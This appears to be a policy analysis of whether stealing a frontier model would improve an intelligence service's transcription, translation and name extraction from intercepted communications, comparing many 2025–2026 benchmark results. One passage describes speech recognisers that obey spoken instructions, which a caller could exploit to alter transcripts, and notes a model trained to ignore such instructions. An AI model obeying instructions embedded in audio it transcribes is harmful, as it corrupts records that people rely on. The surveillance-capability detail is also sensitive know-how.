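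How many times higher the error rate is on telephone calls than on clean speech depends a lot on what counts as clean. In *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps*, Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov (2026) tested two small open-weight models on English telephone conversations and on speeches in the European Parliament. The error rate was 19% to 21% on the calls, about three times the 7% on the speeches. The difference was much larger for the share of outputs they classed as invented, which was 16% to 21% on the calls and 1% on the speeches. They set the threshold for "invented" using parliamentary speech, so on the calls it may also have caught some transcripts that were just very bad.

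Godambe and colleagues also measured how much training on one's own calls helps. They trained a model of about 94 million parameters on 100,000 hours of unlabelled support calls, then on 50 hours per language transcribed by people, plus several hundred hours transcribed by machine.

| Recogniser | Indian English calls | Hindi calls |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 (open-weight) | 28.7% | 49.2% |
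| Google's telephone recogniser (closed) | 27.2% | 36.9% |
| Small model trained on the company's own calls | 12.3% | 16.6% |

In English, choosing Google's closed system over the free one cut the error rate by 1.5 points, and training on the relevant kind of call cut it by another 15. An intelligence service should expect a smaller gain from training, because newer recognisers would probably start with a lower error rate and intercepts are less repetitive than support calls. But a signals agency has a huge number of unlabelled calls, and a few linguists could carefully transcribe 50 hours of them. Israel's Unit 8200 took a similar approach when it trained an Arabic language model on intercepts.

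Radio speech is also hard to transcribe, even when the vocabulary is small. Pilots and controllers use set phrases, mostly in English. *ASTRA* (2026) and *Analyzing and Fine-Tuning Whisper Models for Multilingual Pilot Speech Transcription* (2025) both report an error rate of about 1.2% on simulated controller speech for a version of Whisper tuned to air traffic. That rate is misleadingly low because the model's training data included speech from the same simulation. *ATCCaps* (2026) reports error rates of 14.9% and 20.0% for a tuned Whisper on two collections of air-traffic recordings, with many of the remaining errors in long call signs and place names.

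When several people talk at once, the software must also work out who said what. The usual score counts a correct word as an error if the transcript assigns it to the wrong speaker. Alibaba Token Foundry tested recognisers this way on Mandarin meetings with frequent interruptions. Alibaba's best model had an error rate of 12%, compared with 28% for both Microsoft's and Meta's models and 45% for Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe. On conversations in several languages, the gap between Alibaba and Meta was only about two percentage points. A Chinese service that bugged a meeting room would have no obvious reason to steal an American recogniser to transcribe the recording.

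Recognisers can also fail when callers switch languages. Mansoor and colleagues joined clips in two languages into 400 recordings. With only English selected, Gemini, Whisper and Deepgram lost the other language (transcribed fewer than a fifth of its words) in 86% to 99% of the recordings. Selecting both languages cut this to between 33% and 46%. OpenAI's two hosted recognisers and Meta's lost the other language in at most 20% of the recordings, even with only English selected. An agency often cannot know in advance which languages a caller will use, so a stolen OpenAI recogniser would help, while a stolen Google one could do more harm than good if the operator chose the wrong setting.

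The software around a speech recogniser can matter more than the recogniser itself. Beck and colleagues found that Whisper's error rate was 10.7% when people had marked where each utterance began and ended, and 42.9% when a program cut the same audio every 30 seconds. When Mansoor and colleagues used a speech detector to remove silence before Whisper transcribed the audio, the error rate on whispered English rose from 10.1% to 51.4%, because the detector discarded whispers as silence. A thief who copied only the weights of a commercial recogniser would have to rebuild this software, and could easily lose more accuracy there than the better model added.

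### What a bad transcript is good for

The NSA was searching transcripts long before recognisers were this good. It deployed RHINEHART, its first system for finding keywords in speech, in 2004, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2015). That account and most others draw on documents from Edward Snowden that The Intercept published in May 2015. A 2006 document described a "Google for Voice" that stored rough transcripts along with phonetic representations, according to Common Dreams (2015). Analysts can use the phonetic representations to search for a name by its sound, even if the name wasn't in the recogniser's training data and appears in the transcript as another word.

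The documents suggest that the NSA used speech recognition on calls in Iraq, Afghanistan and Mexico, according to Democracy Now!, but they don't make clear how widely it transcribed Americans' calls. A follow-up article in The Intercept (2015) noted that the main official reviews of NSA surveillance did not mention speech recognition. None of the published accounts gives an error rate. According to an archive entry for The Intercept's *Black Budget for 2013 p.262* (2015), the NSA's budget request for 2013 described setbacks as well as successes. Thomas Drake, a former NSA official, said that the transcripts were imperfect but that he could still "search against" them.

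Search tolerates errors because people repeat themselves. Suppose a recogniser gets a particular word right 60% of the time and the callers say it three times. If the errors are independent, a search has a 94% chance of finding at least one instance (1 − 0.4³). Errors on an unfamiliar name usually aren't independent, because the recogniser tends to make the same mistake each time. An analyst who knows the usual mistake can search for that instead.

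Ranking is also fairly robust to transcription errors, since the general subject of a call usually remains clear. *Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace* (2025) describes software that transcribed pilots' radio calls at an airport without a control tower. The word error rates were relatively high, but a language model working from the transcripts still identified which aircraft was speaking and what its pilot intended with high accuracy. A triage system needs a similar ability to distinguish a call about a shipment from one about a birthday.

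In *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (2026), a language model working from machine transcripts could often still tell what type of action a controller wanted, but it did much worse on call signs and runway numbers. Its score on a measure that weights errors by their danger fell from 0.45 on clean transcripts to 0.07 or less on machine ones. It scored zero when every detail of an instruction had to be right.

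Names have the same problem. For *KeyASRBench*, Wei and Zhao (2026) marked the important phrases, mostly names of products and organisations, in ten hours of Chinese and English recordings and tested seven recognisers on them. Overall error rates were between 5% and 13%, but the recognisers got 14% to 34% of the marked phrases wrong. Two Chinese systems, StepAudio and Qwen3-ASR, were within 0.04 points of each other on ordinary errors in Chinese but almost 15 points apart on the marked phrases. Wei and Zhao had picked many of the clips because Qwen3-ASR and two other models did badly on them, which exaggerates that gap. On separate clips chosen without reference to any model, the recognisers still got 11% to 27% of the marked phrases wrong.

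Errors in negation affect fewer words but do more harm. If the caller says that the machine does not leave on Thursday and the recogniser misses "not", the word error rate barely changes. A keyword search for "machine" still finds the call and the ranking is unaffected, so an analyst will probably see the transcript and, unless she plays the audio, read the opposite of what the caller said.

A service already has a list of the people it is watching, which is more useful for recognising names than a better model. Alibaba Token Foundry measured how often its recogniser found people's names that are rare in ordinary speech. It found 62% without help and 99% when given a list of likely names. A list also raised the rate for Doubao, a rival Chinese recogniser, from 32% to 83%. These are recall figures, and the report does not give the rate of false hits. A recogniser with "Sami" on its list may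 well produce "Sami" when someone says "salami", and a service with thousands of names on its list would have to check how often that happens.

### Letting a language model correct the transcript

The strongest argument for theft is that a stolen model, even one that cannot process sound, can read the recogniser's output and correct words that make no sense in context. Some errors can only be fixed this way. Alibaba Token Foundry gives the example of a Chinese name, Zhang Guisheng, which can be written with different characters that sound the same. The recogniser chose the wrong characters when it had only the audio, but the right ones when it also had the transcript of what people had said earlier. This example did not involve a frontier model, but a frontier model that had also read the case file could presumably resolve more of these errors.

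Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, gave transcripts from ordinary speech recognisers to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-range Google model, first as text alone and then with the audio. They counted the errors the model fixed separately from the errors it introduced.

| Recordings | Error rate before correction | After, text only | After, with audio | Correct transcripts broken, text only | Correct transcripts broken, with audio |
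|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Russian speech on science | 4.0% | 3.3% | 1.8% | 18% | 3% |
| Russian audiobooks | 7.3% | 6.8% | 5.6% | 4% | 3% |
| English medical dictation | 16.1% | 16.1% | 14.5% | 14% | 7% |

On the medical recordings, correction without audio brought no overall improvement, because it introduced about as many errors as it fixed. Some of the new errors were only changes of spelling. But in one case the recogniser had garbled the antifungal drug oxiconazole as "oxyconosol", and Gemini replaced it with "oxycontin", an opioid. An analyst would have spotted "oxyconosol" as an error and might have gone back to the recording, but she would have no reason to do so for the name of a real drug. When Gemini corrected its own earlier drafts without the audio, it introduced errors into 13% to 32% of the drafts that had been right, including one where it changed "loss of hair"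 to "loss of hearing".

With the audio, the same model did much better. It corrected "see you soon" to "seizure", which is what the doctor had said. Kudryavtsev and colleagues had to word the instructions differently for the two conditions, so the audio may not account for all of the improvement. With audio, the open-weight Voxtral improved two of the three sets of transcripts, while OpenAI's GPT Audio made two of the three worse by more than eight points. Gemini 2.5 Flash dates from 2025, and a current frontier model would probably correct more errors and introduce fewer, but it would still have to guess whenever the text alone did not show what someone had said.

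Correction by a language model seems to help least in rare languages, where a service has the fewest linguists to catch mistakes. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026) gave the open-weight model Qwen3 a speech recogniser's five most likely transcripts of each West Frisian sentence and asked it for a corrected one. The error rate rose from 13.5% to between 13.8% and 14.4%. A frontier model may be better at Frisian, but it would face the same difficulty in any language with little written text to learn from.

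A general-purpose model that does the whole job, from sound to text, can fail in other ways. *Your Multimodal Speech Model Says I Have a Face for Radio* (2026) records cases where Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to transcribe a recording or added descriptions of sounds to the transcript. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) lists language-model-based recognisers that translated speech instead of transcribing it, repeated a phrase in a loop, left out most of a recording, or carried out a spoken instruction. A caller who suspected that a machine was listening could exploit this last failure by telling it to write something else. For this reason, the Qwen Team trained Qwen3-ASR to ignore instructions, and a service that stole a general-purpose model would probably have to do the same.

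## Would it translate intercepted messages better?

At the main translation competition in 2025, human judges preferred Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in most of the languages they tested. In 2026, they scored a Chinese system with only 14 billion parameters about level with a newer Gemini, except on speech, where Gemini led by about two points out of 100. So a stolen frontier model would probably translate ordinary messages about as well as a domestic one. It might do slightly better on speech and rare languages, though the evidence on rare languages is weak.

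### How testers score a translation

Testers trust human judgments of translation quality most. In Error Span Annotation, a bilingual annotator highlights each faulty stretch of a translation, marks it as a minor or major error, and then scores the whole passage from 0 to 100. A more detailed method, Multidimensional Quality Metrics, also records the type of each error and adds up penalties, where a major error often counts five times as much as a minor one. Annotators often disagree widely, so small differences between systems are meaningful only when averaged over many passages. When ten annotators scored the same translations between Chinese and English for *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026), their scores for a translation had an average standard deviation of about 16 points.

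A learned metric such as COMET is a neural network trained on past human scores. It takes the original and the translation, sometimes with a human reference translation, and predicts the score a person would give. This costs very little, but the metrics can no longer tell good translations apart. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) compared eight Chinese translations of each of 198 English texts and tested how often a metric picked the one people had scored highest. The six metrics succeeded 14% to 18% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Language models acting as judges succeeded 14% to 22% of the time, and 28% to 37% on translations into Russian.

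Developers can also tune a system to a metric. If a team translates each text many times and submits the version that the metric scores highest, the system's automatic score will rise by more than its quality. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) therefore warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their automatic ranking might favour such systems and that a ranking based on human evaluation would replace it.

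An analyst deciding whether to open a message needs a translation that gets the topic, the names, who did what to whom, and any negation right. Tone, natural phrasing and intact formatting matter for publication but not for this decision. So a model's lead in overall quality may come partly from features the analyst doesn't need. The overall score can also hide errors that matter to her, because one swapped subject in a long passage lowers it by only a few points.

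### What human judges found in 2025 and 2026

The competition takes place at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). In 2025 it covered 30 language pairs, and professional annotators scored the translations for about half of them (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, 2025). The 60 systems translated news, social media posts, fiction and speech, which the organisers chose for their difficulty. Most pairs were from English into another language, including Egyptian Arabic, Bhojpuri and Maasai.

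Gemini 2.5 Pro won in 14 language pairs. *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (Dranch, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had the next most wins and that older services such as Google Translate and DeepL scored below the large language models on every task. The Chinese entry Shy-hunyuan-MT, based on Tencent's Hunyuan, came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but human judges placed it considerably lower. It was still the best system in the track for small open-weight models.

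That result casts doubt on Chinese developers' claims from the time. In Tencent's own tests, its 7-billion-parameter models beat GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro in most comparisons, according to The Decoder's *Tencent open sources two high performing translation models*. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, reported in 2025 that Seed-X, an open-weight translator of the same size, was comparable to Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4o across 28 languages.

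WMT26 covered 23 language pairs, with Kazakh, Belarusian and Eastern Armenian among the new languages. For the spoken part, systems received a video and a machine transcript containing errors, and WMT (2026) planned to have annotators judge the translations against the video alone. That is fairly close to what happens to an intercepted call. Each text also came with instructions, such as using formal address or keeping web-page code intact, and ignoring them counted as a translation error.

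*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) analyses the public human scores for 16 of the pairs. The team's own entry chose each translation from several models' attempts, relying largely on learned metrics. It scored within about two points of the six strongest systems where it chose a translation by Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5, but 14 to 17 points behind all six on the same passages where it chose one by a translation-specialised open-weight model. The metrics did not reflect this gap at all. Google's open-weight TranslateGemma scored best of the seven model families on MetricX, one of the metrics, but its chosen translations averaged only 54 points with human judges. Those by Tencent's HY-MT1.5 averaged 53, and Gemini's averaged 81.

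Part of that gap probably comes from points lost for tone and formatting, which matter little for intercepts. Kanojia and colleagues ran TranslateGemma and HY-MT1.5 with the models' standard prompts, which left out the organisers' instructions. But the gap was widest on spoken passages, at around 24 points, and formatting seems unlikely to explain most of that.

The strongest evidence against stealing a model comes from another Chinese system in the same data. *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter translator built on Alibaba's Qwen3, with an added stage that checks the output. Kanojia and colleagues compared their entry with Lumen, Gemini and GPT-5.5 in turn, each time on the same passages. Combined, these comparisons put Lumen about a quarter of a point behind Gemini 3.1 Pro and two points ahead of GPT-5.5. On spoken passages, Gemini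 led Lumen by about 2.3 points and GPT-5.5 led it by less than one. The comparisons are indirect, and a difference of a point or less could be chance. Google, OpenAI and Alibaba have all released newer models since.

Gemini's two-point lead on speech is small. In the same data, people translating from scratch averaged 0.30 major errors per passage, compared with 0.55 for Kanojia and colleagues' entry, and scored about six points higher on the passages that both translated. At that rate, a two-point lead would mean roughly one fewer major error in every ten passages.

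Human judges may miss some real differences between the best systems. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports a sample in which WMT's annotations could not separate seven of eight systems, while a more detailed procedure sorted the eight into seven distinct levels. Automatic rankings do not solve this problem. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) ranked Lumen near the top of WMT26, as human judges did, but it placed human translators working from scratch in the middle, while human judges placed them first.

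### Major languages and rare ones

A Chinese service most needs translations into Chinese, but WMT scored these only from English and Japanese in 2025 and only from English in 2026. For other source languages, the evidence comes from automatic scoring. The most useful scores are in *Hy-MT3*, in which Tencent tested recent American and Chinese models alongside its own new translator. Tencent gave every translation two scores, one from an open-weight OpenAI model and one averaged from two Chinese models, made by DeepSeek and Alibaba.

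| Test | Best American model, OpenAI judge | Best Chinese model, OpenAI judge | Best American model, Chinese judges | Best Chinese model, Chinese judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to and from 32 languages | 92.3 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 92.1 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 94.1 (GPT-6.1 Sol) | 96.2 (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) |
| Chinese to and from 64 rarer languages | 90.1 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 89.1 (Qwen3.8 Max) | 93.9 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 96.1 (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) |
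| WMT26 texts, 20 pairs | 81.7 (GPT-6.1 Sol) | 83.5 (Qwen3.8 Max) | 89.5 (GPT-6.1 Sol) | 92.6 (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) |
| Mandarin to and from Tibetan, Uyghur, Mongolian, Kazakh and Cantonese | 71.8 (GPT-6.1 Sol) | 70.2 (Hy-MT3) | 92.1 (GPT-6.1 Sol) | 92.2 (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) |

DeepSeek's model ranks first in every row of the last column, where the same model is one of the judges, so that column deserves little weight. With the OpenAI judge, American models lead by at most 1.6 points, and the Chinese models are ahead on the WMT26 texts. The first two tests use FLORES-200, a set of sentences public since 2022, so any of these models may have been trained on the answers. That would raise all the scores and narrow the gaps between them.

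For text in major languages, neither human ratings nor automatic scores show a clear lead for frontier models. The switch from older translation programs to large language models brought a bigger improvement. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) reports automatic scores on WMT26 of 68.2 for Google Translate and 81.6 for Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3.5. An intelligence service still using an older program could gain about 13 points by downloading a free model.

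The choice of domestic model matters much more for rarer languages. Hy-MT2, Tencent's previous translator, scored 63.9 with the Chinese judges on the 64 rarer languages paired with Chinese. Its successor, released the same year, scored 91.5. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B scored 80.5 when it answered without reasoning first. Comparing a stolen frontier model with Hy-MT2 would have shown a large benefit from theft, but downloading a better model would have removed most of that benefit.

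Human evidence is more limited for rarer languages. In Kazakh and Armenian, Kanojia and colleagues penalised output in the wrong language, which left almost only translations by Gemini and GPT-5.5. Their entry then came within about three points of the strongest systems in Kazakh and about one point of them in Armenian. This suggests that small translation models can fail badly in such languages, sometimes by writing in a different language, but it does not show that a large Chinese model would.

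### The languages a Chinese service needs

A Chinese service collecting abroad would presumably want to translate English first, then Japanese, Korean, Russian, Hindi and the languages of Southeast Asia. Chinese companies have commercial reasons to translate nearly all of these well. Much of what the service collects in Taiwan will be in Mandarin and need no translation.

At home, the Chinese state also monitors people who speak Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. According to *The Party's AI*, a December 2025 report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, the government was backing language models for these four languages with the stated aim of monitoring and controlling text, audio and video communications in them. The institute said that DeepSeek and most other commercial models were not good enough at the time, and that companies had little reason to spend heavily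 on such small groups of speakers.

Companies have done more since then. Tencent had already made translation between Mandarin and Kazakh, Uyghur, Mongolian and Tibetan a priority for its 2025 models, and *Hy-MT3* tests Mongolian in its traditional script and Kazakh in Arabic script, as they are written in China. With the Chinese judges, Hy-MT3 scored 83.9 on the minority-language test without reasoning first, compared with 50.7 for Google's Gemma 4, also without reasoning, and 55.8 for Microsoft's translation service. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 92.1, but with reasoning, which usually takes at least several times as much computing.

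It is hard to know how reliable these numbers are. The two sets of judges differ by about 20 points on the same GPT-6.1 Sol translations in the minority languages, but by only about three on Chinese paired with the 32 larger languages. Either the Chinese judges miss errors in the translations, or the OpenAI judge is too weak in Tibetan and Uyghur to score them accurately. *North Small Translate* reports that training against a language-model judge made the model's translations worse in a few low-resource languages, which Cohere, its developer, attributed to the judge's weakness in those languages. A Chinese service has native speakers of all four languages and could settle the question by having them check translations of a few hundred test messages.

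Any advantage GPT-6.1 Sol has in Uyghur is probably worth more than one in English, because the service has fewer linguists who can correct mistakes in Uyghur. But DeepSeek's model tied with GPT-6.1 Sol according to one set of judges, and Hy-MT3 was within two points of it according to the other. The possible advantage seems a weak reason to steal a model when the state is already paying for models in these languages.

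### Searching in one language for something said in another

An analyst often doesn't need a whole archive in her own language. She can search in Chinese for messages in Tagalog. One method translates the query, and another translates every message in advance and searches the translations. Both can work with poor translations, much as keyword search can work with rough transcripts. The software can also store several possible translations of each word. If "plans" was the first choice and "drawings" the second, a search for "drawings" will still find the message.

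IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started a programme called MATERIAL in 2017 to develop this kind of search. Research teams had to use English queries to find text and recordings in languages such as Swahili, Tagalog and Somali, with little translated text to train on. They also had to produce short English summaries so that someone who didn't know the language could judge whether each result was relevant. The scoring penalised missed documents, and it penalised false alarms heavily. Boschee and colleagues described one system, SARAL, in 2019 as a tool for "rapid document triage", and it had the best overall results in the programme's most recent evaluation. US intelligence was therefore funding triage from imperfect translation several years before ChatGPT.

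Newer systems can search without translating. An embedding model converts each passage into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists, even in different languages. The software converts the archive once, converts each query as it arrives and returns the passages whose lists are closest to the query's. This method can find a message about "blueprints" when the analyst searched for "drawings", though it is worse than a word search at finding an unusual name.

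Stealing a chatbot would be an odd choice for searching messages. OpenAI and Google offer embedding models separately from their chatbots, as they do speech recognisers, so a thief with only a chatbot's weights would have to train it further before it searched well. Alibaba's Qwen3 Embedding and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's BGE-M3 are free to download, and each covers more than 100 languages. They could still perform poorly in a rare language, and nobody will translate a message that the search doesn't return.

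### Slang, speech and code words

Intercepts are mostly informal, and translators do worst on informal language. Speech was the hardest category at WMT25, probably because of errors in the transcripts, and the organisers noted that even the best systems struggled with non-standard language. At WMT26, Kanojia and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 88.6 on text-only documents and 74.7 on documents with video or screenshots, which were mostly speech and social media posts. The lead of about 2.3 points over Lumen on spoken passages is the best estimate of what a stolen model would have added in 2026.

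Translation models can lose names in informal text. In an example from Tencent, Hy-MT2 translated the personal name Xia Yuyu as "summer rains". The English sentence was fluent, but an analyst searching for Xia Yuyu would not have found it. Hy-MT3 got the name right, but the Chinese judges still found at least one mistranslation in 32% of 5,000 real-world samples, compared with 56% for Hy-MT2.

Some models also refuse to translate, and some add things that nobody said. The conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists a set of test texts for these failures. A commercial chatbot trained to avoid violent subjects could refuse to translate the messages an intelligence service cares about most, so a thief would have to test for refusals before relying on it.

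None of these tests measures how well a model handles coded talk. Even a perfect translation of the call about Sami would not identify "the doctor", and someone would still have to work that out from other messages and the case file.

Better translation can matter a great deal when a single message uses slang or leaves something out. For example, a Chinese intelligence service might have the stolen text messages of an engineer at an American defence contractor. One message to a friend says, "Wants the drawings by Thursday. Bet." In recent American slang, "bet" means "sure, I'll do it". The engineer has also left out "he" at the start of the first sentence. The message therefore means that another man has asked for the drawings and the engineer has agreed to supply them.

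Chinese sentences can also omit the subject, and readers often assume the missing subject is the writer. A weak translator might therefore produce the Chinese for "Want the drawings by Thursday, I'm betting on it," which makes the engineer seem to be the one asking for drawings. An analyst looking for people who might hand over documents would conclude that the engineer was asking for late paperwork, and would close the file.

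The mistake would make almost no difference to triage. Both translations mention drawings and a deadline, and the message comes from an employee of a defence contractor, so the ranking software would put either version on the analyst's list. The better translator helps only when she reads the message. If she received 100 flagged items a week, all of them speech, using Gemini instead of Lumen would spare her roughly ten major errors, and probably few of those would reverse the meaning. On written messages like this one, Gemini's measured lead was close to zero.

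A linguist could fix this translation in a minute, and 100 items a week is few enough to check. The service could also translate each flagged item with two domestic models and send only the disagreements to a linguist, although that would miss any mistake both models made. A stolen model would be most useful where no linguist is available, mainly for rare languages, but the evidence of a frontier lead is weakest there. Even with the correct translation, the analyst needs the engineer's earlier messages to identify the man who wants the drawings.

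## Would it extract names and relationships more accurately?

A stolen frontier model probably wouldn't extract names much more accurately than an extractor the service had trained itself. In tests from 2026, small models trained for a particular set of names or relationships beat large models without that training, often by more than ten points out of 100. Large models do better when the categories are new or the text is messy, but some that do this well are free. Small gains could still add up, because a name has to be processed correctly at several steps in a row.

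### What the software has to find

Suppose a service has stolen this email: "Met Dan in Lisbon on 3 June. He introduced me to Irina Petrova from Corvane Marine. Bobby was there too."

Extraction software first marks six items in the email and labels them by type: three people (Dan, Irina Petrova and Bobby), a place (Lisbon), a date (3 June) and an organisation (Corvane Marine). It then works out who each name and pronoun refers to (coreference resolution). "He" is Dan, "me" is the sender, and Bobby may be the Robert Hale in the sender's address book. Finally, it extracts relations: the sender met Dan in Lisbon on 3 June, Dan introduced the sender to Petrova, and Petrova works for Corvane Marine. It should not record a meeting between Bobby and Petrova, because it's unclear from the email whether they met.

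Testers usually report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the software gets Dan, Lisbon, 3 June and Irina Petrova right, marks "Corvane" instead of "Corvane Marine", and misses Bobby. Under strict scoring, four of its five marks are right (80% precision) and it found four of the six items (67% recall), so its F1 is 73%. Under relaxed scoring, which accepts "Corvane", its F1 is 91%. An analyst wouldn't mind losing "Marine" but might mind a great deal about missing Bobby, yet strict scoring penalises the loss of "Marine" more heavily.

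### Categories known in advance

A service that knows which categories it wants can have people label a few thousand examples and fine-tune an existing model, or train it further, on them. The usual choice is a BERT-type model, a small network that labels each word of a text instead of writing an answer. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (Zhan, Wang and Huang, 2026) compared such models with eight fine-tuned open-weight language models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. On CoNLL2003, a set of news articles with four categories, the best model of each kind scored about 94%. GPT-3, which was given examples but not fine-tuned, scored 91%. On OntoNotes, which has 18 categories, the best fine-tuned models scored 91% to 92% and GPT-3 scored 82%.

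GPT-3 is old, but newer models also do worse without training. *BERT-based Models vs. Large Language Models for Low-Resource Named Entity Recognition* (2026) found that a BERT-type model beat Google's Gemini by more than 20 points in Marathi, an Indian language. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) found a much larger gap for detailed medical categories. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026), Christou and Tsoumakas tested relation extraction by giving each model a text and two names and asking how the two were related.

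| Task | Model trained for the task | Large model without that training | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names in news, four categories | 93.9% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 90.9% (GPT-3) | Zhan and colleagues |
| Names in Marathi | 91% (MahaBERT) | 70% (Gemini) | *BERT-based Models vs. Large Language Models for Low-Resource Named Entity Recognition* |
| Detailed Japanese clinical categories | 91.4% (best open-weight model) | 30.0% (Qwen3.6-35B) | *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* |
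| Relation between two given names, seven tests | 82.8% (Qwen2.5 0.5B) | 69.3% (GPT-5.4) | Christou and Tsoumakas |

These comparisons are unfair to the large models because they had never seen the labelling rules. Zhan and colleagues found that language models often chose the wrong type because they interpreted the categories differently from the test's definitions. An analyst who only wants to find Petrova wouldn't notice most of those errors.

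A thief could also fine-tune the stolen model, given enough chips. None of these tests fine-tuned a frontier model, but size seems to matter only a little among models trained for the task. Christou and Tsoumakas saw no improvement on general text when they replaced a trained half-billion-parameter model with one six times as large from the same family. In the Japanese test, trained models with at least 13 billion parameters beat the BERT-type ones by 4 to 8 points, but a service can download models of that size.

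Small extractors are also far cheaper. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) put the cost of sorting a million texts by topic at $7 to $11 with small trained models and $463 to $2,702 with large commercial ones. Costs can also differ widely among commercial models. *Knowledge-augmented Agentic AI for Mental Health Medication Information Seeking* (2026) estimated that extracting names from one collection of posts would cost $4,991 with Claude Sonnet 4 and $777 with GPT-4.1-mini. A thief wouldn't pay these prices, but they roughly indicate how much more computing the larger models need.

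### New categories and long documents

An analyst may want to find every shipping agent and front company in an archive without having any labelled examples. GLiNER, a family of small open models, takes the names of categories as input and marks the text that matches them. *GLiNER2* (2025) reports that the second version scored 59% on CrossNER, a test with categories from fields such as politics and music, which was close to GPT-4o's score. But *The Million-Label NER* (2026) reports only 31% to 33% for another version of GLiNER on OntoNotes, where trained models score about 90%.

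Large models seem to have an advantage here. *On-Device Named-Entity Recognition* (Chaganti, 2026) tested small models without any extra training. On social media posts full of unfamiliar names, the largest GLiNER scored 60% and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B scored 51%. On long articles, Qwen3 led 68% to 60%. Combining the answers of three much larger models by vote scored 75% on the posts, 15 points above the best small model. One of the three was a cheap Google model, and the other two, from Nvidia and Mistral, were open-weight, so an intelligence service could probably get much of that gain without stealing a model.

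Chaganti's results also cast doubt on tests in which a language model writes the answer key. When people corrected a machine-written key for the long articles, all three GLiNER models scored 3 to 4 points higher, and the language models scored up to 3 points lower.

The choice of open model can affect accuracy more than any lead a frontier model is likely to have. *LLM-Guided Ontology-Driven Knowledge Graph Construction from Unstructured Text* (2026) tested eight open models with the same basic instructions and custom list of categories. Their strict F1 scores ranged from 4% to 49%, and the best model, a 24-billion-parameter one from Mistral, scored 16 points higher than a larger one from Alibaba.

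Relations are harder to extract than names, especially when they run across sentences. A report that mentions 30 people and companies contains 870 ordered pairs (30 × 29), most with no stated relation. *DOREMI* (2026) describes a test in which a GPT model had to find every related pair in a document, given a list of the names in it. The model scored about 8% on DocRED, a set of Wikipedia articles with 96 kinds of relation, and found only 5% of the relations. GPT-5.4 scored 56% on a revised version of that set when Christou and Tsoumakas told it which pair to consider. The tests also differ in other ways, but finding the related pairs is clearly a large part of the difficulty.

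*GLiNER-Relex* (Stepanov, Lukashov and colleagues, 2026) compared its own small extractor with GPT-5-mini, a compact OpenAI model. Neither had been trained on the test datasets. The small extractor scored higher on DocRED (31% to 19%) and slightly lower on CoNLL04, a set of single news sentences (40% to 42%). It took 0.9 seconds per document, compared with 64 for GPT-5-mini. Both were too inaccurate for their relations to be used unchecked.

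Fine-tuning also helps with relations. In *Cross-lingual Relation Extraction with Large Language Models* (2026), it raised the share of relations that a model got exactly right from 32% to 72% in English and from 29% to 67% in Romanian. Model size may matter more for relations than for names. *Agents-K1* (2026) compares a small trained extractor with a 32-billion-parameter model, which is still small by frontier standards. The extractor matched the larger model on names but scored only 32% on CoNLL04 relations, against 48% for the larger model.

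There is less evidence on how well models work out whom a pronoun such as "he" refers to. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) reports that language models did worse than systems trained for the task when they also had to find the words that refer to someone. The usual tests also consist mostly of short documents, often under 1,000 tokens (*Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution*, 2026), so they can't show which model would do better with a long file in which "he" refers to someone named many pages earlier.

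### One person, many spellings

Arabic has no single spelling in Latin letters. Abd al-Rahman becomes Abdurrahman in Turkish, and people typing Arabic on phones often use digits such as 3 and 7 for sounds that English lacks. How they do this varies by dialect, and *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects* (2026) compares five. A service that stores each spelling of a man's name as a different person will miss his connections.

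In sanctions screening, as in other record linkage, a program that needs little compute first searches for similar names, and a person or a model then judges the candidates. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) measured how many listed people each step missed, using invented bank customers based on people on the British and European sanctions lists. For Turkish spellings of Arabic names, a program that compared letters found 69% of the listed people. Adding an embedding model raised this to 74%. Three open-weight models, from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google, then judged the candidates. Across all kinds of spelling, they wrongly dismissed about 2% of the listed people among those candidates.

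A better judge could therefore recover at most about 2% of the people the search passed to it, while the search had already missed 26% of the people whose names had Turkish spellings. Either a frontier model or a domestic one could help by listing likely spellings before the search.

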